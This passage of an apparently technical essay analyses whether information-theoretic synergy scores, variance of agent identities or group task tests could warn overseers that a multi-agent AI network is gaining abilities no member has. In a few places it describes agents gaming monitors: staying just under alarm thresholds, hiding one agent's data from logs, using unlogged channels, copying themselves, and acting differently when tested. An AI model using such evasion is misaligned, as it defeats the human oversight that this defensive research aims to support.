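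Riedl and Rosas use these results to argue that the pairs had synergy in the information-theoretic sense. They start with the total information that the human (H) and the AI (A) carry about the outcome (Y), and try to rule out every piece except synergy:

1. Unique AI information can't exceed I(A;Y). They look only at questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, where they take I(A;Y) to be about zero. People still did better with AI on these questions, by 0.80 in the statistical model (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01).
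2. Under MMI, redundancy can't exceed what the human alone provides, which is close to zero on questions that people find very hard.
3. Unique human information can't explain the gain, they argue, because people improved on questions that neither side could solve alone, and because ability with AI is a distinct trait.
4. Whatever remains must be synergy.

If the 0.80 is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, it would raise a 50% chance of success to about 69%. People can't have achieved such a gain by copying the answers the AI gave when it worked alone. But the conclusion about synergy still depends on what A measures.

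If A records whether the AI solves a question alone, it has the same value for every question in step 1. A constant can't have synergy with anything, so restricting the questions this way also removes the synergy. If A is instead what the AI writes during the conversation, it can contribute synergy, but the AI's failure to solve a question alone no longer shows that I(A;Y) is zero. For example, the AI might give the right formula and then make an arithmetic mistake that the person corrects. It might also succeed once the person rephrases the question, and the person could then copy its answer.

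A second attempt can also help without any new information. People answered incorrectly alone and then correctly with AI on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. On a test with four options, someone who guesses at random and then switches to another option at random goes from wrong to right a quarter of the time (¾ × ⅓). The increase with difficulty is unsurprising, because people have more wrong answers to correct on hard questions.

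Riedl and Rosas give as further evidence that people's theory of mind predicted how well they did with AI but not how well they did alone. The estimated gain from AI for people with no theory of mind was about zero (−0.07), but the interval, from −0.84 to 0.70, doesn't rule out a gain nearly as large as the 0.80 above.

### Does drawing out someone's knowledge count as synergy?

The AI might also help people use knowledge they already have. Riedl and Rosas argue that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge doesn't appear in the person's answers alone and emerges only through the interaction.

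We can test this with a simple case. Suppose someone has learned the answer to a yes/no question but can't recall it alone, and so guesses. If the AI asks, "Have you seen a problem like this before?", the person remembers and answers correctly. The amount of synergy depends on what we measure:

| What represents the person | What the AI does | Target | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer the person has learned | Always asks | The pair's answer | 0 |
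| The person's guess when alone | Always asks | The pair's answer | 0 |
| Whether the person has learned the answer | Asks half the time | Whether the person recalls it | 0.5 |

In the first row, the person's memory determines the pair's answer, so the full bit is unique to the person. In the second row, the guess and the AI's question together carry no information about the pair's answer. That information comes from the person's memory, which nobody measured. Riedl and Rosas are right that it is missing from the person's solo answers, but that doesn't mean the two measured sources carry it in combination.

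The third row does have synergy. Recall requires both the knowledge and the reminder, so if half the people have learned the answer, this is the AND gate, with 0.5 bits of synergy under BROJA and MMI. A bell that rang half the time would produce the same synergy if it reminded people equally well, so this kind of synergy doesn't show that the AI contributed any knowledge of its own.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving some people a second attempt with no help, others a generic reminder, and the rest a conversation with the AI. Riedl and Rosas mention that Riedl and Weidmann's study also estimates a decomposition directly and finds positive synergy. This estimate is better evidence than the argument by elimination, though it also depends on which variables represent the person and the AI.

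### From one network to several agents

Apart from the human-AI studies, all of this evidence is about units inside a single trained network. This includes Pigozzi and Levin's study of "agents", in which the measured parts were two halves of one agent's hidden layer. The findings could apply to teams of separate agents only if several conditions held.

For a team of agents to develop useful synergy, something would have to adjust how they combine their information. Training a neural network changes its units together to improve one shared result, so useful combinations can form. Developers usually train language-model agents separately and then connect them with prompts. The closest parallel to such a team is a reservoir computer, in which the internal connections stay fixed and only the readout is trained. By analogy, a team of unchanged agents might develop useful synergy if it had a coordinator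 trained on the team's results.

The agents would also have to depend on one another. Unlike an attention head, an agent can often solve a mathematics problem by itself. A team of capable agents may succeed through redundancy, or because one member does all the work, and synergy would then be a poor indicator of the team's performance. Synergy and performance are more likely to be linked on tasks that no member can do alone.

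Agents would have to communicate well enough to use what they jointly know. Units in a network pass numbers to one another at every step, while agents exchange messages that others may misread or ignore. If communication is poor, a team may have synergy that it can't use, like the two XOR agents when they never exchange messages.

Finally, the measurements would need enough data. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had about 6,000 time points for each pair of heads, while agents in a typical guessing game play a few dozen rounds at most.

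Researchers could test the link between synergy and performance directly by adapting the head-removal experiment to a large team of agents. They would replace the agents that rank highest in synergy with agents that send uninformative messages, then compare the drop in performance with the drop from replacing randomly chosen agents in the same roles. The test would need both tasks that one agent can manage and tasks that require several. If synergy matters for what only the team can do, replacing the high-ranking agents should lower performance more than replacing the random ones, mainly on the tasks that require several agents.

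## Whether these statistics can give early notice of network-level competence

Replacing a team's most synergistic agents would show whether synergy matters for abilities the team already has. People who oversee networks of agents would also like advance notice of new abilities, which tests of single agents may not reveal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear in a network whose members each fall well short of it, an idea known as the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

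A financial report is one example of work that a group of agents can do but none of them could do alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary. A network that did the same across enough fields would have general ability.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think this could happen gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone installs a better orchestrator. It could even happen without an orchestrator if agents find and hire one another. They are describing a future network, and they worry that nobody would recognise the change at first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case, in which specialised agents gain a dangerous "joint capability" by interacting, although no single agent has crossed a risk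 threshold.

### What Tomašev and colleagues would monitor

They propose three things to track:

- the hardest tasks that any coalition of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- consolidation in the interaction graph (the record of which agents deal with which), especially stable groups that exchange a lot of information.

One proposed sign of a patchwork AGI is that the group routinely succeeds, across a broad range of fields, at tasks that no member can do alone. The change may be continuous, so the proposal includes tracking trends as well as thresholds.

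Their section on monitoring adds that overseers should look for sudden jumps in collective problem-solving, particularly when agents are also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. It also recommends tracking "information flows" but doesn't explain how to measure them. It includes no synergy statistics, whether from partial information decomposition, O-information or the practical criterion Ψ.

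The interaction graph is the easiest of the three to record, but it shows only which agents interact. Ten agents that kept copying the same database to one another would form a dense, stable group with no new ability. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that agents can be hard to track, because they may disappear and restart, copy themselves or create sub-agents.

They warn that any fixed indicator is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, meaning that it becomes less reliable once agents have a reason to manipulate it. Agents might keep their transactions just below the level that triggers an alarm, for example, so the researchers recommend hidden triggers that change over time. Synergy scores would be easy to evade. If ten agents preserve the parity of their bits and one keeps its bit out of the log, the other nine bits carry no information about the parity, and the score falls from 1 bit to zero.

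### Synergy without competence, and competence without synergy

There is a theoretical reason to hope that synergy would rise before network-level competence appears. Riedl and Rosas suggest that as systems become more capable, limited resources push them from redundancy towards synergy, which lets the same number of parts carry more information. But they note that synergy is fragile, since losing one part can destroy it. A network that does important work reliably may therefore need a lot of redundancy.

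Two simple networks show that neither property guarantees the other. In the first, ten agents preserve a random parity. Ψ is 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes/no macro variable, but the parity isn't useful for any task, so an alarm based on Ψ would be a false positive.

Riedl and Rosas would avoid this false alarm by requiring information about task-relevant outcomes. That works if the overseer knows which task to examine, but with patchwork AGI, the overseer is trying to find out which new tasks the network is about to master.

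The second network, which is closer to what Tomašev and colleagues expect, has a router and two specialists, one in law and one in medicine. Every question has a yes/no answer, with both answers equally likely. Each specialist is always right in its own field and guesses at random in the other. The router reads each question and passes on the answer of the right specialist. On an evenly mixed set of questions, each specialist alone gets 75% right on average, while the network gets all of them right.

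When only law questions are analyzed, the law specialist's answer carries 1 bit about the correct answer and the medical specialist's carries none. All the information is unique to one agent, so synergy is zero. The same is true for medicine, with the roles reversed. A network could therefore become competent in a thousand fields, one specialist at a time, with no synergy in any of them.

The result changes if the analyst pools the two fields without recording which field each question belongs to. Each specialist's answer then carries 0.189 bits about the target. Together the answers carry 0.5 bits, because they determine the target when they agree and give no information about it when they disagree. Both specialists' answers have the same statistical relationship to the target, so BROJA and minimum mutual information (MMI) both give 0.311 bits of synergy.

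The router can also count as one part, with the field of the question as its state, and the two specialists together as the other. The specialists then carry 0.5 bits, the router alone carries none, and all three together carry 1 bit, so the synergy is 0.5 bits under any redundancy function that gives no negative pieces.

| What the analyst measures | Total information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| One field at a time | 1 | 0 |
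| Both fields pooled, specialists only | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Both fields pooled, router against specialists | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both fields pooled, specialists silent outside their field | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row uses BROJA or MMI and again omits the router. Both measures give half a bit of synergy, even though one specialist supplies the whole answer to each question and the other outputs nothing. The network is equally competent in all four rows.

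With ten fields instead of two, the score for the router against the specialists rises to 0.92 bits, so this version of the score increases with breadth. However, it would be just as high if every specialist answered by coin toss in every field and the analyst used the network's output as the target instead of the correct answer.

### What an early indicator has to show

Neither property implies the other, so synergy could serve as an early indicator only if the two usually occur together in practice. Evidence that it is an early indicator would have to show that the score rises long enough before a new ability appears for someone to act, and that it seldom rises when no new ability follows. The score would also have to work on tasks not used to calibrate it, with data that an overseer can obtain.

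Riedl found that ten-round scores in the guessing game were associated with success, which is the closest thing to an early score for groups of agents. But nearly a quarter of the groups had finished by round ten, so the score would have come too late for them. A 15-round window loses about 40% of the data. Riedl also did not test the association's predictions on new groups. And the study measured whether a group would win a game it was already playing, not whether it would gain a new ability.

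Estimating synergy also takes time. By the rule of thumb from Lorenz and colleagues, a pair of agents with two states each needs more than 64 observations. If the agents start working together in a new way, the estimate will mix old behaviour with new until about that many observations have been recorded after the change.

Riedl and Rosas predict that a neural network will shift to synergy when it starts to generalise. Even this shift would give little notice, because they would count the prediction as confirmed if O-information turned negative during the jump in accuracy, when it could show that the network had begun to generalise but not warn of it in advance.

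The evidence on new tasks is limited. All the guessing-game results come from one game, and in the reinforcement-learning study by Pigozzi and Levin, the results on the most complex task did not fit the pattern.

Getting the data may be harder still. Computing the measures requires the state of every relevant agent, but when a network spans several companies, each company may have logs of only its own agents. One missing agent can hide the pattern, as with the ten-bit parity.

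Riedl and Rosas rank evidence about synergy in five levels: detecting it, locating it, identifying its causes, controlling it and using it to predict. At the highest level, prediction, they list only conjectures. Their conjecture for groups of agents concerns reasoning about others, but they propose testing it on attention heads inside a single model. That test wouldn't show whether synergy in a network of agents predicts what the network will later be able to do.

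### How many alarms would be true

Even an accurate indicator can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 1% of networks are about to gain a dangerous ability. An indicator catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 95% of the others (its specificity). Among 10,000 networks, 100 are about to gain the ability and 90 of them set off the alarm. So do 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 networks. The share of alarms that are true is

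90 / (90 + 495) = 15%.

The share depends heavily on how common the ability is and on the specificity. With sensitivity still at 90%:

| Networks about to gain the ability | Specificity | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% |

A positive result from a second, equally accurate test would raise the 15% to 77%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Repeating a synergy score wouldn't meet this condition, because isolated agents with steady habits can produce a false positive, and the same habits can produce it again when the score is repeated.

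An alarm that is right 15% of the time could be acceptable if it only leads to a closer look. The overseer would examine 585 networks instead of 10,000 and miss 10 of the 100 that matter. Shutting down every network that set off the alarm would be much harder to justify.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the sensitivity or specificity of any synergy score for this purpose. Measuring them would require records from many networks, including some that later gained abilities their members lacked. No one appears to have collected such records. A significance threshold of 5% gives a specificity of 95% only if the null model reproduces everything that ordinary networks do.

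The signal in a single group may also be weak. In the guessing game, the evidence for Ψ became strong only when Riedl pooled 600 groups, which someone overseeing one network can't do.

### A model of how roles form

In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) presents a mathematical model of how agents come to take different roles, and derives from it a warning sign that doesn't involve synergy.

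In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to "go" or "defer". If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If one goes and the other defers, the one that goes gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents with no way to coordinate choose at random and average 2.5, so splitting the roles adds an average of 1.5 points per agent. Puelma Touzel compares this to agents that share a codebase or a queue of tasks and get in each other's way when they all do the same thing.

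Each agent has an identity, a list of numbers that summarises what it has done in different kinds of task. Roles develop through feedback:

1. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how its identity compares with the other's for that kind of task.
2. An agent with the higher identity tends to go, and one with the lower identity tends to defer.
3. Each action shifts the agent's identity a little in the same direction, so an agent that goes now is more likely to go next time.
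4. Over a longer period, the conventions that link identities to roles grow stronger if the agents who follow them earn more.

Identities also fade over time and vary at random. Whether roles form depends on whether the feedback is stronger than the fading, which the loop gain measures for each kind of task:

Λ = β g (1 − ρ) u / γ.

Here β is how strongly actions change identities, g is how sharply an agent's choices respond to a difference in identity, ρ is the correlation between partners' identities, u is the strength of the convention and γ is the rate of fading. A small difference x between an agent and the average changes at the rate −γ(1 − Λ)x, plus noise. Such differences fade if Λ is below 1, but if Λ is above 1 they grow until the agents split into those that usually go and those that usually defer.

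An operator can push a network over this threshold by changing only how its agents are paired. With random pairing, ρ is 0. If the operator pairs the agents with the highest identities with those with the lowest, ρ approaches −1 and the loop gain doubles. A network with a gain of 0.6 would rise to 1.2 and form roles, but tests of individual agents would show no difference. If agents are bad enough at reading one another's identities, though, the gain stays below 1 even with the best pairing.

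### Reading the pattern before roles appear

Below the threshold, random differences between agents fade more slowly as the gain rises, so at any moment the agents' identities are more spread out. If v₀ is the variance that identities would have without feedback, the actual variance is

v = v₀ / (1 − Λ).

A monitor can therefore calculate the gain from the variance, using Λ = 1 − v₀/v. Suppose the variance is 10 times v₀ for coding tasks, twice v₀ for research and 1.25 times v₀ for scheduling. The gains are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If better communication raises all three in proportion, coding roles will form once the gains have risen by 11%, research roles once they have doubled and scheduling roles once they have reached five times their original values.

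When the relevant directions aren't known in advance, the monitor can calculate the covariance matrix of the identities, which records how each pair of their components varies together. The matrix's eigenvectors are the directions along which roles will form, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them.

The pattern of gains determines how the roles appear:

| Gains for different kinds of task | How roles appear as the overall gain rises |
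|---|---|
| All equal | All at once |
| Each a fixed fraction of the previous one | One at a time, at steady ratios |
| One large, the rest small and equal | One, then a long gap, then all the rest |
| Spread like those of random, overlapping conventions | Slowly at first, then in a burst |

The first row describes an avalanche in which all the roles form together, so someone who waits for the first roles to appear has no earlier ones to extrapolate from. The variance can still give notice, since it will be rising equally for every kind of task. This case may be common, because the model's dynamics lead to equal gains when agents have enough signalling capacity for all their conventions to reach full strength.

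The process in the third row can look finished when more roles have yet to form. Puelma Touzel compares two networks that each form one role axis when the largest gain reaches 1. The remaining roles all appear when the overall gain has risen 13-fold in one network and 104-fold in the other. Before the 13-fold rise, counting the roles that have formed cannot distinguish the two networks.

### What the warning requires

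The two networks differ only slightly beforehand. When the largest gain is 0.95, the variance of identities in the other directions is 7% higher in the first network than in the second. If identities are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from N agents is about √(2/N) times the variance. Reducing that error to half the 7% gap in any one direction takes about 1,600 agents.

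For a team of ten, the variance estimate has a standard error of about 45%. A gain of 0.3 raises the variance by only 43%, so it would be hard to distinguish from no gain. A gain of 0.9 raises the variance tenfold, which should be detectable even in a small team, although the formulas assume a very large population.

The monitor also needs an accurate value of v₀, because a 7% error would be as large as the gap between the two networks. The formula assumes that v₀ is the same in every direction, but in a real network the randomness of individual encounters could make v₀ larger where conventions are strong, and the estimated gains would then be too high.

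The variance is a less reliable warning when the gain changes quickly. At a gain of 0.9, differences take ten times longer to fade than without feedback, so the variance takes longer to adjust when the gain changes. If the operator changes the pairing rule overnight and the gain jumps from 0.6 to 1.2, the variance never passes through the range that would have served as a warning. An operator who had measured the gain beforehand could still have calculated that doubling it would cross the threshold. Forecasts also become outdated as conventions strengthen, though the order and grouping of the roles should stay predictable for longer than their timing.

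Puelma Touzel assumes that agents present their identities truthfully, that they meet new partners each time instead of working in fixed teams, and that the kinds of task never change. The paper tests the equations in simulations, including one with 2,500 agents, but reports no data from language-model agents. Puelma Touzel acknowledges that such agents depart from rational play in ways that no simple formula describes.

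Access may be the biggest practical obstacle. The platform running the agents would have to store their identities or reconstruct them from a log of encounters. Below the threshold, each action provides little information about an agent's identity, so reconstruction takes many observations. The operator may not want to help, either. In one example, rearranging the tasks so that roles appear in a more predictable sequence reduced the benefit of coordination by about 40%. Agents may also use channels the platform doesn't log. Puelma Touzel cites a report of about 18,000 posts by autonomous agents on public wikis.

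Even a correct forecast would predict only roles, and the Llama 3.1 8B groups in the guessing game showed that roles don't guarantee ability. A network could also become competent without crossing any threshold in this model if a router assigns the roles.

### Synergy scores in the same model

In the model, when the population is very large and the network is below the threshold, the agents' identities are statistically independent of one another. Total correlation and O-information measured at any single moment are therefore zero, however close the network is to forming roles.

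Scores that involve time behave differently. The table shows them for one kind of task, at a lag of 1/γ, the time an identity would take to fade to 37% of its value without feedback. The third and fourth columns give a pair's emergence capacity, and the last gives Ψ for the average identity of ten agents. All three are in bits and follow from the model's equation for small differences.

| Loop gain | Variance relative to v₀ | Emergence capacity, MMI | Emergence capacity, BROJA | Ψ |
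|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.23 | 0 | 0.62 |

MMI and Ψ rise as the threshold approaches, so in this model they would work as early indicators. But they rise because each agent's identity becomes more persistent, and isolated agents with steady habits produce the same false positive. BROJA isn't affected by steady habits, and it stays at zero. A monitor would learn as much from the variance, or from how strongly each agent's identity correlates with its own past, with less data and no redundancy function.

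A synergy score could still be useful where agents depend on one another in ways that this model leaves out. For example, the variance of agents' identities might show nothing in a fixed team whose members each hold part of an answer.

### Testing agents in context and groups on tasks

Overseers can experiment on agents as well as observe them. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts have shared it. The agents' responses depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction that had shared, so an agent might react differently to one contact out of two than to five out of ten. Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

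When Baumann and Starnini measured the responses in context, they could predict how posts would spread in full simulations with language models, including the tipping points. This is better evidence of prediction than exists for any synergy score in groups of agents, but the spread of posts is a much simpler outcome than competence at new tasks.

The most direct approach is to test the group on tasks, as in the first of Tomašev and colleagues' three proposals. The tester gives each task to every agent alone and then to the group, with the same tools and a comparable budget, and counts the tasks that only the group completes. The agents that preserve a random parity would score zero, and the network with the router would get full credit in every field it covers. The tester doesn't have to choose a redundancy function, lag or macro variable.

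Task tests can give some early notice if abilities grow gradually. A group that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 60 independent attempts, so a tester could find the ability while it is still unreliable. Estimating the synergy of a single pair takes about as many observations.

The drawback is that the tester has to choose the tasks and the groups. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and a large network can form far too many to test them all. Agents might also behave differently if they recognise a test, and a coalition that forms spontaneously may be hard to recreate.

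A new orchestrator is easier to deal with, even though it is the source of the sudden jump that worries Tomašev and colleagues. The operator can connect it to copies of the agents in a closed environment and run the task tests before installing it in the real network, so the warning doesn't depend on detecting a faint signal in the agents' ordinary behaviour.

These tests would also provide data for judging synergy scores. Before each change of orchestrator, researchers could record the network's synergy, the variance of its agents' identities and its results on existing tasks. They could then check which of these best predicted success on new tasks after the change. If synergy improved on forecasts made from earlier task results alone, it would be worth monitoring and could help testers decide which of the many possible groups to examine first.
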